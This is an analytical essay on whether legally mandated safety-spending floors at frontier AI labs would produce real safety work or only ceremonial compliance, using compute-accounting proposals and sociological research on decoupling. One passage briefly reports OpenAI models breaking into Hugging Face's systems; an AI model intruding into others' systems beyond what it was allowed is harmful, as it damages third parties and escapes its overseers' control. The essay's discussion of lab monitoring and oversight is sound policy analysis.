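# Would Mandated Safety Budgets at AI Labs Become Ceremonial Compliance?

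## What a mandated safety budget would require, and what labs spend now

A mandated safety budget legally requires an AI developer to devote at least a set share of its resources to safety. The developers in question are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models. Their safety work includes research on why models misbehave and how to train them not to, tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring of models in use, and security against break-ins and theft. All of these labs already do some of this work, but they also compete with one another, and chips and engineers assigned to safety can't be used to build the next model. A mandate would take away some of a company's freedom to decide how to divide its resources between the two.

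A mandated safety budget would not necessarily make AI safer. Ceremonial compliance means meeting a rule's visible requirements without making the change it was meant to bring about. A lab under a spending rule might reclassify existing costs as safety spending, publish the resulting percentage and carry on as before. It might also hire good researchers, give them plenty of chips and then ignore what they find. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the rule is drafted.

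### Base, floor, definition, enforcement

A rule mandating a safety budget has to specify the minimum share (the floor) of some total (the base) that labs must spend on safety, which activities count as safety, and who checks the figures and punishes false ones.

A hypothetical company, the example lab, spends $10 billion a year on research and development (R&D), including $600 million, or 6%, on safety. A 5% floor would not require it to spend more on safety. A 25% floor would require another $1.9 billion, and a floor of one third would require about $2.7 billion more than it spends now.

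Those sums assume that the base is money, but it could also be compute (computing power, which labs measure in chip-hours) or payroll. Suppose $8 billion of the R&D budget buys compute and $2 billion pays staff, and safety takes $400 million of the compute and $200 million of the payroll. The lab then devotes 5% of its compute, 6% of its money and 10% of its payroll to safety. Under an 8% floor, it would comply only if the law used payroll as the base. These figures are invented, but safety probably does take a larger share of payroll than of compute, since a lot of safety work consists of people reading, arguing and rebuilding things.

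Measuring a safety budget in money is convenient because companies already keep audited accounts. But a lab's finance department decides what to charge an internal team for chips the company already owns, and how much of the rent and legal costs to assign to each project, so the safety share of spending can change even if the work stays the same. Headcounts depend on job titles and on how the lab counts an engineer who spends a third of the week on safety tests. Compute use is recorded by machines. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and most of the 2026 proposals use it as their base. The machine records reliably show how many chip-hours a job took, but deciding whether its purpose was safety requires judgement.

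A compute base also misses staff time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide push that began in April 2026. Managers moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, researchers rotated out of model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Hardly any of this would show up in chip-hours. An end-of-year headcount could miss it too, because the moves were temporary and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

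A drafter who sets the budget in compute still has to define which uses count as safety and whether the share is of all compute or only R&D compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown for a lab under no restrictions. Capability R&D takes 64% of all its compute, R&D with little effect on capabilities takes 4%, classifiers that watch for misuse take 4%, serving customers takes 19%, serving customers in ways that also feed back into training takes 2%, and 7% sits idle. If only the non-capability R&D counts as safety, this lab uses 4% of its total compute for safety, or about 6% of its R&D compute. Adding the misuse classifiers raises the share of total compute to 8%. A floor of 5% of all compute would therefore require a change from this lab if the classifiers don't count, but if they do, the lab would already comply without misreporting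 anything.

Deciding what counts as safety work is the hardest of the four choices, partly because much safety research also makes models more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, define capability work broadly in order to limit it, and accept that the definition will cover some harmless projects. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a limit on capability research, because a small job can add little to the total. But if a minimum safety budget used the same rule, safety work that needs little compute would earn the lab almost no credit, however valuable, while a wasteful experiment on thousands of chips would earn a lot.

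Enforcement is mostly a question of access. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants labs to report regularly how they use their compute and outside auditors to verify the reports. The auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see went where the company says it went, and also that there is no further compute they cannot see. Dean and Larsen work out a procedure:

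1. The company logs every job, with its chip-hours, owner, type of chip, code and data.
2. It converts the various chips into a common unit, and a mixture of AI and human reviewers sorts the jobs into capability work and the rest.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of some 30 non-capability projects, which it picks at random in proportion to their compute.
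4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The sample of projects may be the most useful item, since a knowledgeable reader could learn from thirty descriptions roughly what the company means by safety. Dean and Larsen say that a determined company could get around their baseline method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, the error could be larger than an initial floor of 5%.

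### The numbers people have proposed

The best-known early figure comes from a May 2024 article in *Science*, in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to allocate at least a third of their AI R&D budgets, measured in money, to safety and ethical use. The appeal included no auditor or penalty, and "ethical use" could cover many kinds of spending.

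By 2026 the proposals explained more fully how a mandate would work. The most complete is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group. It would require each lab to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, or to donate that compute to outside safety nonprofits. The minimum would start at around 5% and rise to around 25% once the arrangement seems to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Labs would have to publish the research unless auditors with full access to the records granted an exception. For the near term, the group recommends a pilot with a minimum between 5% and 20%.

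The group set the starting point at 5%, low enough that one would be "fine even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities". They allow for compliance that might be entirely ceremonial at first, and use that period to find out how labs behave. That seems a reasonable way to begin, provided somebody has the authority and the courage to raise the minimum later.

The 25% minimum is also far more demanding than it sounds. It applies to all of a company's compute, and the plan also requires about 70% to go to serving outside customers, which leaves about 5% for capability research. Safety would then take about 83% (25/30) of the compute not serving customers. Without the customer minimum, the lab in Dean and Larsen's illustration could meet the 25% by moving compute within R&D, and safety would take about 37% of its R&D compute. Bengio and colleagues' call for a third of R&D budgets is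 much less demanding than the plan, even though a third is more than 25%.

A floor alone does not determine who gives up the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that can take extra safety compute from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also delays better services for customers. In the model, taking compute from customers sacrifices less when they stand to gain a lot from development finishing sooner. When they stand to gain less, taking some from capability research also becomes worthwhile. A regulator who wants the floor to slow capability research therefore needs a separate clause to require this, such as the AI Futures Project's customer minimum. Otherwise a lab can meet the floor by serving fewer customers and leave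 its research unchanged.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026, proposed tying the floor to model capabilities, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. At the time ptd used as a reference point, the strongest public model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. At 205, labs would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety, and that share would rise as capabilities grew. The author would prefer commitments from the companies but would settle for government pressure on them.

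The reasoning behind these two numbers is rough, as ptd admits. The 25% is the midpoint of an estimate that safety accounts for 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost. The 205 comes from comparing Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion in damage, with a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which caused $3 to 6 billion and which ptd treats as arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. If danger doubles with every 5 points of ECI, the 36 points from 169 to 205 multiply it by about 150, which brings the Binance loss up to the scale of Chernobyl. There is no particular reason to think danger doubles at that rate, and the 25% is borrowed from construction costs, which are a very different base. The capability trigger is a better idea, because it gives labs notice and doesn't require anyone to agree today on how dangerous current models are. Even so, ptd says that 25% so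 late "seems like a bad joke" compared with the plans that would hold capability research below a fifth of compute.

The AI Futures Project's writers have since shifted towards limits of that kind. In the blog edition of their plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping capability research and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) by about a year. A cap frees compute without setting how labs must use it. In their example of a paced lab, non-capability research rises from 4% to 11% of compute, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

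### What the law asks for

Current law is much softer than any of this. The nearest thing to a safety budget is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to give the people responsible for managing large-scale risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, access to information, and compute. The company's management body has to oversee the allocation, but the code sets no percentage. A company therefore has no number to aim at or game, but a regulator who thinks the allocation is too small has to show that it was inappropriate to the risk, which is harder than showing that a company spent 4% when the law requires 5%.

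California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws regulate what a company must write down and disclose, but neither sets a minimum amount it must spend on safety.

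They could still cover the reporting half of a budget rule. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs first put their compute disclosures into the SB 53 framework and later move them to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial statements.

That route depends on the state laws surviving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act, would be better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic's chief executive has since outlined the legislation he favours in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. None of these is a minimum safety spend, though a legislator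 could write the last two as limits on compute. The percentages in circulation come from academics, a policy group and a forum post.

### What the labs disclose

Two figures from the summer of 2026 give some idea of actual spending. They look comparable and are not.

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research driven by AI systems took about 12% in the same period. The estimate appeared in Anthropic's 17 September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents such numbers as a snapshot. The company expects them to shift if labs agree to slow down together, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them.

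The figure is useful but limited, because it covers about a week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. A low share of compute also doesn't prove neglect. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips running for a long time, while a safety researcher may learn a good deal from a small model or a few thousand transcripts. The 150 engineers Anthropic moved in the spring were doing safety work by most definitions, and few of them probably needed many chips for it. Judging how seriously the company takes safety would require knowing the share of staff who work on it as well as the share of compute.

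Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new system monitors the riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an OpenAI post of 18 August, gives two reasons for the new safeguards. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level for hacking ability.

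The denominators differ, then. Anthropic divided its safety compute by all its R&D compute. OpenAI divided the cost of monitoring by the cost of the jobs under monitoring, and how large a part of the company's work those jobs make up decides everything. If they used a tenth of R&D compute before monitoring began, the overhead comes to about 2% of the new total. If they used half, it comes to 9%, and if they used all of it, 17%. The numerators differ too, because OpenAI's figure leaves out alignment research and every other kind of safety work. One cannot say from these numbers which company spends more. (The 20% also has nothing to do with OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its compute to research on controlling superintelligent AI.)

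Neither percentage captures the safety decisions that may have set labs back the most that year. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic froze changes to its own reinforcement learning environments for about a month in the spring, and flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty. These decisions delayed work, but a delay doesn't add to spending on safety compute or salaries. A lab that made such a decision every quarter could therefore miss a spending floor that a lab that never made one could easily meet.

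### Telling a real budget from a ceremonial one

Suppose Congress requires labs to spend at least 25% of their R&D budgets on safety, and a year later the example lab, which used to spend 6%, reports 25%. If its total budget is still $10 billion, a real increase would take $1.9 billion from other work. For example, a training run might have started late or shrunk, a product team might have lost people, and the job logs would include safety projects that did not exist the year before. If the increase were ceremonial, only the reported safety spending would change, because the same people would be running the same jobs under new codes.

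A lab may spend real money on safety without giving its safety team any influence, so the next thing to check is its release schedule. Over a year, the team should have found at least one problem serious enough to delay a launch or stop a run against an executive's wishes, and there should be a record of who won. OpenAI's two-week stop in August is the kind of evidence to look for. If a lab quadrupled its safety staff and still launched everything on schedule, it might have been lucky or had no serious problems, but luck would be hard to believe after several years.

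The auditors' files should also show some disagreements with the company, such as jobs that an auditor reclassified as non-safety work or a published percentage that the company later had to correct. If the auditors sign every year without raising a query, it would be worth checking whether they ever had access to the job logs.

Harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. A lab that starts monitoring its models properly will catch misbehaviour it used to miss, so its reported incidents may well rise in the first years of a budget that is working. A lab could also pass every test above, with new funding, staff whom managers listen to and accurate accounts, and be no safer because the research it paid for didn't work. Telling these cases apart requires figures from before and after the rule, and Anthropic's 6% covers only about a week.

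## How organisations adopt rules without changing their work

If a lab reported a 25% safety share while its staff kept running the same jobs, it would be an example of what sociologists call decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure and its work or results. They have described it in schools, hospitals and companies for almost fifty years. Decoupling can arise without anyone planning a fraud, and outsiders often help sustain it. In a few well-documented cases, the gap has closed.

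### Why rules and work drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures, such as departments, job titles and written procedures, because society expects a proper organisation to have them. They called these expectations "myths", meaning beliefs that people take for granted, whether or not they hold in a particular case. They thought the usual explanation, that formal structures help people coordinate complicated work, was incomplete. Earlier researchers had kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and never carried out their decisions, yet formal structures continued to spread.

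An organisation that meets such an expectation gains legitimacy, meaning that investors, courts and employees accept it as properly run and ask few questions. An organisation that ignores the expectation looks negligent. Safety is one of Meyer and Rowan's examples: a company needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid charges of negligence, and no-smoking signs protect it whether or not anyone enforces them.

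The expected structures then interfere with the work. They are general, while the work varies from case to case, so a government-mandated curriculum may not suit the children in a particular classroom. They also cost money without raising immediate output. A university that hires a Nobel laureate gains reputation and perhaps grants, but gets less teaching for each dollar. Different outsiders also expect different things, so an organisation that tries to please them all ends up with structures that contradict one another.

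An organisation in this position could refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise to reform later. Meyer and Rowan think it would lose support by doing any of these. The stable solution is to keep the structure for outsiders and let staff do whatever is practical. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look at it closely. They state goals vaguely and count activities instead of results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," as Meyer and Rowan put it, and schools record attendance and certificates more readily than learning.

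Inspection threatens this arrangement because it would record the gap between the rules and the work. Organisations therefore try to minimise inspection or turn it into a ritual. Inspectors often go along with this. Accrediting agencies, boards and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value because that is easier and more predictable than finding out what people do. Everyone relies on what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence, the assumption that other people are doing their jobs in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insist that this is not fraud, and that staff who share the confidence often try hard to make things work. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), however, say in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that organisations that decouple have to avoid close inspection because it would expose them as frauds.

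Meyer and Rowan's article is a theoretical essay that offers propositions for others to test, and it draws heavily on schools and hospitals. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product, and they listed R&D units among the examples. A customer can inspect a car, and a bad carmaker loses sales, but it is much harder to show that a high school graduate was badly educated.

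Managers at a frontier lab can learn from customers and benchmark scores within days whether a new model is good, so they have every reason to supervise capability research closely. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a safety project made a catastrophe less likely. Safety work will therefore probably drift from its official purpose more easily than the lab's other work, even in an otherwise very well-run company.

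### Money not spent, and money spent to no effect

For decades, researchers mostly looked for organisations that announced a policy and didn't carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy-practice decoupling. They argue that a second kind, means-ends decoupling, has become more common and does more damage. In this kind, an organisation carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal.

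Bromley and Powell expect policy-practice decoupling to be likely when an organisation adopts a policy mainly for appearances, can't afford or doesn't know how to carry it out, or has staff who dislike it. The literature review *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* notes that weak monitoring also makes it more likely. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling when outside monitoring and penalties force the organisation to act, but nobody can trace how its actions affect the goal. They say the organisation then grows more complicated, reforms itself endlessly and often diverts resources from its main purpose.

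A safety budget could fail in either way. Suppose the law sets a floor of 10%, and the example lab must raise its safety spending from $600 million to $1 billion. In a policy-practice failure, the lab reports $1 billion, but by midsummer $300 million of the new money has gone back to product teams that were behind schedule, which leaves the true share at 7%. An auditor who can read the job logs has a fair chance of finding this out. In a means-ends failure, the lab spends the full $1 billion as reported, and the auditor is right to sign the accounts, but the extra $400 million pays for thousands of repetitions of tests that the lab's models already pass.

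Neither failure requires bad intentions. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, which charities had borrowed from business, often because a funder required it. Ninety-three had a plan or were writing their first, and the documents they called strategic plans differed enormously. Some charities lacked the will or the skill to carry out their plans. Others followed theirs routinely, although the plans were only loosely connected to the charity's purpose. A lab legally required to quadruple its safety spending in a year might honestly try and still fail to find enough people who could use the money well.

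The reason a company fails to carry out its policies matters for enforcement, though. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews to compare how 17 multinational companies handled demands for social responsibility. Companies under the same pressure failed to carry out their policies for different reasons. Managers tended to fake compliance deliberately when outsiders knew much less than they did. The failure came from muddle when outsiders made conflicting demands and managers disagreed about what was going on. Both explanations could apply within the same AI lab, because labs know far more about their models than any regulator and also face demands to be safer, faster, cheaper and more open. Fines can deter faking, but they won't do much where managers can't agree on what safety research is.

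Means-ends decoupling is also a matter of degree, since some measures in a policy can work while others don't. Kalev and colleagues' 2006 study of 708 American employers between 1971 and 2002 found that diversity training and manager evaluations did little to bring more women and Black men into management. Giving particular staff or committees responsibility for the result led to broader gains and made the other measures work better. The review of the literature cites the study as a case of companies spending heavily on diversity practices that had little effect, but that is true of only some of the practices. On that evidence, who is responsible for a safety budget may matter as much as its size.

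### How vague law lets companies define compliance

*Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), by the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, examines how American employers responded to an unclear rule. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to avoid it. Employers created equal opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures. These were visible signs of attention to the law, and they left managers considerable freedom over whom to hire and promote. Edelman calls them symbolic structures because they demonstrate compliance whether or not they achieve it.

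Edelman's later work examined how courts treated these structures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended complaints procedures as protection against lawsuits well before judges agreed that they offered any. As more employers adopted the procedures, they came to look like normal practice for a responsible employer, and judges began to treat them that way. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that an employer could defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the means provided. This ruling gave complaints procedures real legal value. Edelman uses the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which the companies a law regulates come to define what it means.

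*When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to defer to such structures, inferring fair treatment from their presence without asking whether they worked. Court opinions are a biased sample of disputes because most cases settle, but that alone is unlikely to explain a trend over more than thirty years.

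The same thing could easily happen with AI. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" resources for managing large-scale risks, and nobody yet knows what counts as appropriate. Suppose one lab appoints a safety resources committee and publishes an annual report. Law firms recommend the idea to other labs. A regulator with a small staff starts asking every lab whether it has a committee, and a few years later a judge accepts the committee as evidence that the resources were appropriate. Nobody has checked whether the money was enough, even though everyone involved has been honest.

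A numerical floor removes some of this ambiguity, but it remains unclear what counts as "safety". If the law doesn't define the term, labs will probably define it through their own accounting habits, with the first few labs to report having the most influence.

Edelman's evidence is partly encouraging. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read the 1992 study as showing that the law changed organisations' structure first and then their practice, even though employers had a large say in what compliance meant. An equal opportunity office gives people somewhere to take complaints and employs staff whose job is to address them.

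### The price of strict rules

Precise law can remedy vagueness, but Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that precision has its own drawback in opaque fields. These are fields where observers can't easily tell what organisations are doing, connect it to outcomes or measure those outcomes. Wijen's main example is the voluntary standards behind labels such as Fairtrade, which are meant to assure shoppers that a distant farm treats its workers and soil decently.

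Wijen traces opacity to three sources:

- The causes are tangled, so organisations often don't know what would help.
- Practices vary a great deal, so an organisation that copies its neighbour may copy the wrong thing.
- Behaviour is hard to observe, so some will pretend.

Standard-setters respond with detailed uniform rules, strong incentives backed by monitoring, and training in approved methods. These improve compliance, but a uniform rule suits some places badly, a narrow rule can shift the problem elsewhere, and organisations that have to follow approved methods stop looking for better ones. As standard-setters push harder for compliance, they may therefore achieve less of their original goal.

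Bans on child labour are Wijen's clearest illustration. Inspectors can check them and they seem obviously right, but some small farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing them could lower a poor family's income and make the children less likely to go to school. In very poor regions, limits on hours and tasks, combined with a duty to provide schooling, might protect children better, but they are much harder to inspect.

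AI safety looks opaque in all three respects. Researchers disagree about which work reduces risk, labs do safety work in different ways, and most of it happens out of sight. Records of chip-hours would make the work much more visible but would hardly help show which work reduces risk. A strict compute floor could therefore end policy-practice decoupling but leave means-ends decoupling in place, since it would reward wasteful experiments and give auditors no grounds to object to them. A rule that credited any project the lab sincerely believed in would avoid that distortion but would be very easy to abuse.

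Wijen suggests some ways to soften the trade-off. Rule-makers can think through side effects before setting a rule. They can select and train participants so that more of them share the goal, which allows simpler rules. They can also combine a few fixed principles with separate rules for different circumstances. For a safety budget, that might mean a common minimum with different tests for spending on security, monitoring and long-term research.

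The argument is conceptual. Wijen illustrates it with cases but doesn't measure how much of the goal is lost as rules become stricter. The studies of sustainability standards that Wijen cites disagree: some find a benefit, some a small one, and some no benefit or even harm. Wijen also thinks the trade-off is weaker in transparent fields such as sport, where strict drug tests needn't undermine fair play. Better measures of AI risk would thus make strict rules less likely to undermine their goal, which is a reason to fund those measures early, perhaps from the safety budget itself.

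### A test with announced spending

Share buybacks are a useful comparison for a safety budget because in both cases a company names a sum and then decides whether to spend it. In a buyback, a board announces that the company will buy its own shares, up to some amount. In the late 1980s, investors wanted evidence that managers would return spare cash to shareholders instead of wasting it, and announcing a buyback provided some evidence of this. But the company could then buy few shares or none.

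In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied which large American companies carried out the programmes they announced. According to the literature review, the sample was 412 industrial and service companies between 1985 and 1991. Companies were more likely to announce a programme and leave it unused when their top executives had power over the board. They were also more likely to do so when the people in charge knew a company could get away with it, either because they had done something similar with another policy or because they had ties to companies that had.

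This is good evidence that the gap depends on who can hold executives to their word, but weaker evidence about how a legal minimum would work. A buyback announcement permits spending without requiring it, and a company may have a sound reason to stop, such as a rise in its share price. A lab that spent less than the legal minimum would face a penalty. The finding about experience probably does apply to AI labs, since executives, lawyers and accountants move between them and would take any effective workaround with them.

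### When the ceremony became real

Decoupling can also undo itself. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) used interviews and archives to study a government agency in a post-communist country that allocated public funds to subsidiary offices. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting method that was supposed to calculate each allocation, but senior managers who had built their careers under the old regime kept dividing the money by discretion and negotiation, and the calculations were mostly for show.

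To produce convincing calculations, however, the agency had to hire people who understood budgeting, and those people believed in the method. Their beliefs started a shift towards allocating money the way the agency's documents had always claimed, but the shift took hold only as the old managers lost influence and the recruits gained power over the allocations. The literature review, which dates the material to 2004–2008, concludes that the ideology of powerful leaders affects how far decoupling goes and whether it lasts.

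*The Myth Incarnate* (Hallett, 2010) describes a faster and rougher change at an American city primary school between 1999 and 2001. The school had accepted the language of accountability while its teachers largely ran their classrooms as they liked, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Then a new principal arrived with a mandate to put accountability into practice, and began to watch lessons and check how teachers worked. Researchers call this recoupling, because it closes the gap that decoupling had opened. The teachers experienced it as turmoil because they lost routines that had helped them make sense of their work, and they organised against the principal.

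In this case, a manager with authority over the people doing the work and the support of superiors closed the gap between policy and practice. The study doesn't show that the children learned more as a result, and closing the gap helps only if the policy is a good one.

Newly hired safety staff might do for an AI lab what the budget specialists did for the agency. A large increase in safety spending would mean hiring, and many people who go into AI safety care about it much more than most accountants care about allocation formulas. They also want the respect of colleagues in other labs and in universities. Even a lab that hired them for show would employ several hundred people with their own view of what the money was for.

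Several things count against it. The agency's specialists worked on the very decisions that were in dispute, whereas a safety researcher usually has no say over release dates or the allocation of chips. Studies of workplace safety call this a "sidecar" function, in which safety staff work alongside the organisation without influencing its direction (Voxted, Kappel and Hasle, *Lost in Translation*), and AI ethics staff have described something similar in interviews. A lab can also choose to hire people who won't make trouble. And the agency's old managers had the support of a declining regime, while the executives who want to release models quickly have the support of paying customers.

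The biggest difference may be the time available. Even the four years covered by the agency's records would span several generations of AI models, so a gradual change in attitudes could come too late to affect the models that worried the legislators. Hallett's school changed within two years, but only because the person who wanted the change was already in charge. The equivalent at a lab would be a safety chief with the power to stop a training run and a board willing to back that decision.

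Whether the floor is set on payroll or compute also affects how many new advocates for safety a lab gains. A payroll floor brings in people, some of whom might eventually move into leadership. A lab could meet a compute floor largely by assigning more chips to its existing safety team, which would add very few advocates.

### What to expect from a spending floor

None of these studies concerns a safety budget at an AI lab, so the following are predictions, some of them firmer than others.

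- Offices, titles and reports would change before the work did. Within a year or so, most labs would probably have a similar committee and a similar annual statement, while their job logs still differed widely. Public language would be a poor guide to the difference. Brandtner (2021) compared what nonprofits told a survey with what they wrote on their websites, and found frequent mismatches even though professional staff and evaluation reduced the exaggeration.

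- If auditors couldn't read the job logs, some labs would report money that they hadn't spent on safety. Westphal and Zajac's result suggests looking first at labs whose chief executive dominates the board. Compulsion might make matters worse, since research that Bromley and colleagues cite on the global spread of stock exchanges found more decoupling where coercion had driven adoption. American employment law was compulsory too, though, and seems to have changed practice in the end.

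- Better auditing would shift the problem from unspent money to ineffective spending. Labs would favour projects that are expensive, easy to classify and easy to document. The definition of safety would need frequent revision, and a growing part of the budget would go to people who administer the budget. This is the prediction to worry about most, because a regulator could easily mistake it for success.

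- Over time, regulators would come to accept whatever the large labs usually did. The period for influencing those habits is short, perhaps the first two or three rounds of reports.

- Labs would resist measurement of results more than measurement of spending. A percentage can satisfy outsiders without revealing much about the work, whereas a test of whether the safety research changed any model might embarrass everyone, including the regulator who approved the spending.

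- In some labs the budget would become more real with time, mainly where safety staff gained control over chips or releases. A sensible early sign would be a former safety researcher in a job that decides one or the other.

Meyer and Rowan would expect a lab to keep inspectors out, yet Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor its figures, and its chief executive wants the law to place evaluators inside labs. The theory may fit AI companies less well than it fits schools. Or the company may be trying to influence what inspection will consist of, as Boxenbaum and Jonsson would expect of an organisation that can't avoid scrutiny altogether. It should help to know what the evaluators may examine and whether they may publish their findings without the company's permission.

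## How companies respond when the law sets a minimum spend

A lab's response to a spending floor depends partly on how much it already spends. Let B be the base, S what the company already spends on safety, and m the share the law requires. If S is at least mB, the company can carry on as before. If S is smaller, the company has to close a gap of mB − S. The example lab spends $600 million of its $10 billion on safety, so its gap under a 25% floor is $1.9 billion.

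The lab can close that gap honestly by spending more on safety, shrinking the base, or moving work outside it. If it takes the money from other research, it must spend another $1.9 billion on safety. If it leaves its other research alone, it must raise its total budget by (mB − S)/(1 − m), or about $2.53 billion, because safety spending counts as R&D and so increases the base.

Cutting other research is a poor way to meet the minimum. Each dollar cut lowers the required safety spending by only 25 cents, so a lab that refused to add anything to safety would have to cut its R&D to $2.4 billion. Moving research outside the base also raises the share spent on safety, but the work still gets done. If the law counts only research inside the company, the lab might pay a contractor $2 billion to produce training data it used to make itself. The base would fall to $8 billion, the required safety spending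 to $2 billion, and the gap between that requirement and current safety spending to $1.4 billion. The lab could do this without lying, and the requirement would be $500 million lower than the legislature probably intended.

| Response to a 25% floor | R&D base | Safety spending | Other research, inside or outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the floor | $10.0bn | $0.6bn | $9.4bn |
| Shift money within R&D | $10.0bn | $2.5bn | $7.5bn |
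| Add new money | $12.5bn | $3.1bn | $9.4bn |
| Cut other research only | $2.4bn | $0.6bn | $1.8bn |
| Move $2bn of work outside, then shift money | $8.0bn | $2.0bn | $8.0bn |

In India, companies that already spent more than the legal minimum seem to have changed their spending in response to the law. This model predicts no change, because managers chose their level of spending for their own reasons, and a lower minimum gives them no new reason to change it.

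### India's 2% rule

India was the first country to make companies spend a share of their profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which covers areas such as schools, health and the environment. Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 requires companies above certain thresholds for profit, sales or net worth to spend 2% of their average profit over the previous three years. Companies have a wide choice of what to fund, but spending in the normal course of business doesn't count, nor does anything that benefits employees.

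At first the rule was "comply or explain". A company had to set up a board committee and publish a policy, but it could spend less than the required 2% if it gave reasons. A company that neither spent the money nor explained why faced a fine of 10,000 rupees plus 1,000 rupees for each further day, or less than $6,000 for a full year.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, examined how share prices reacted when a news report on 6 August 2010 revealed that the government was planning compulsory spending of 2% of profit. They compared companies just above the profit threshold with companies just below it, which should have been similar in other ways. The companies above lost about 3% of their value relative to those below, so investors evidently didn't think the spending would pay for itself. A permanent claim on 2% of profit should cost shareholders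 about 2%, and the rest may reflect the expected cost of committees, consultants and disclosure.

The spending figures are harder to interpret, because most companies didn't have to disclose any before the rule took effect in the 2015 fiscal year. Dharmapala and Khanna tracked companies that were and weren't subject to the rule from 2012 to 2015, and estimate that it raised the share reporting some social spending by about 33 percentage points. They counted missing figures as zero, so part of the rise may be spending that companies were already doing but hadn't reported.

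A cleaner comparison comes from India's 100 largest listed companies, because the securities regulator had made them disclose their spending a year earlier. Fifty-five of them made a profit and had full figures for both years. The 45 that started below 2% raised their average spending from about 0.8% of profit to about 1.5%. The ten that started at or above 2% cut theirs from about 2.7% to 2.2%. Spending had varied widely across companies, but a large group now spent 2%.

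The first group increased its spending by 8.5 billion rupees and the second cut its spending by 3.4 billion, which offset 40% of the increase. The ten companies could have such a large effect because they had accounted for more than half of the spending before the law.

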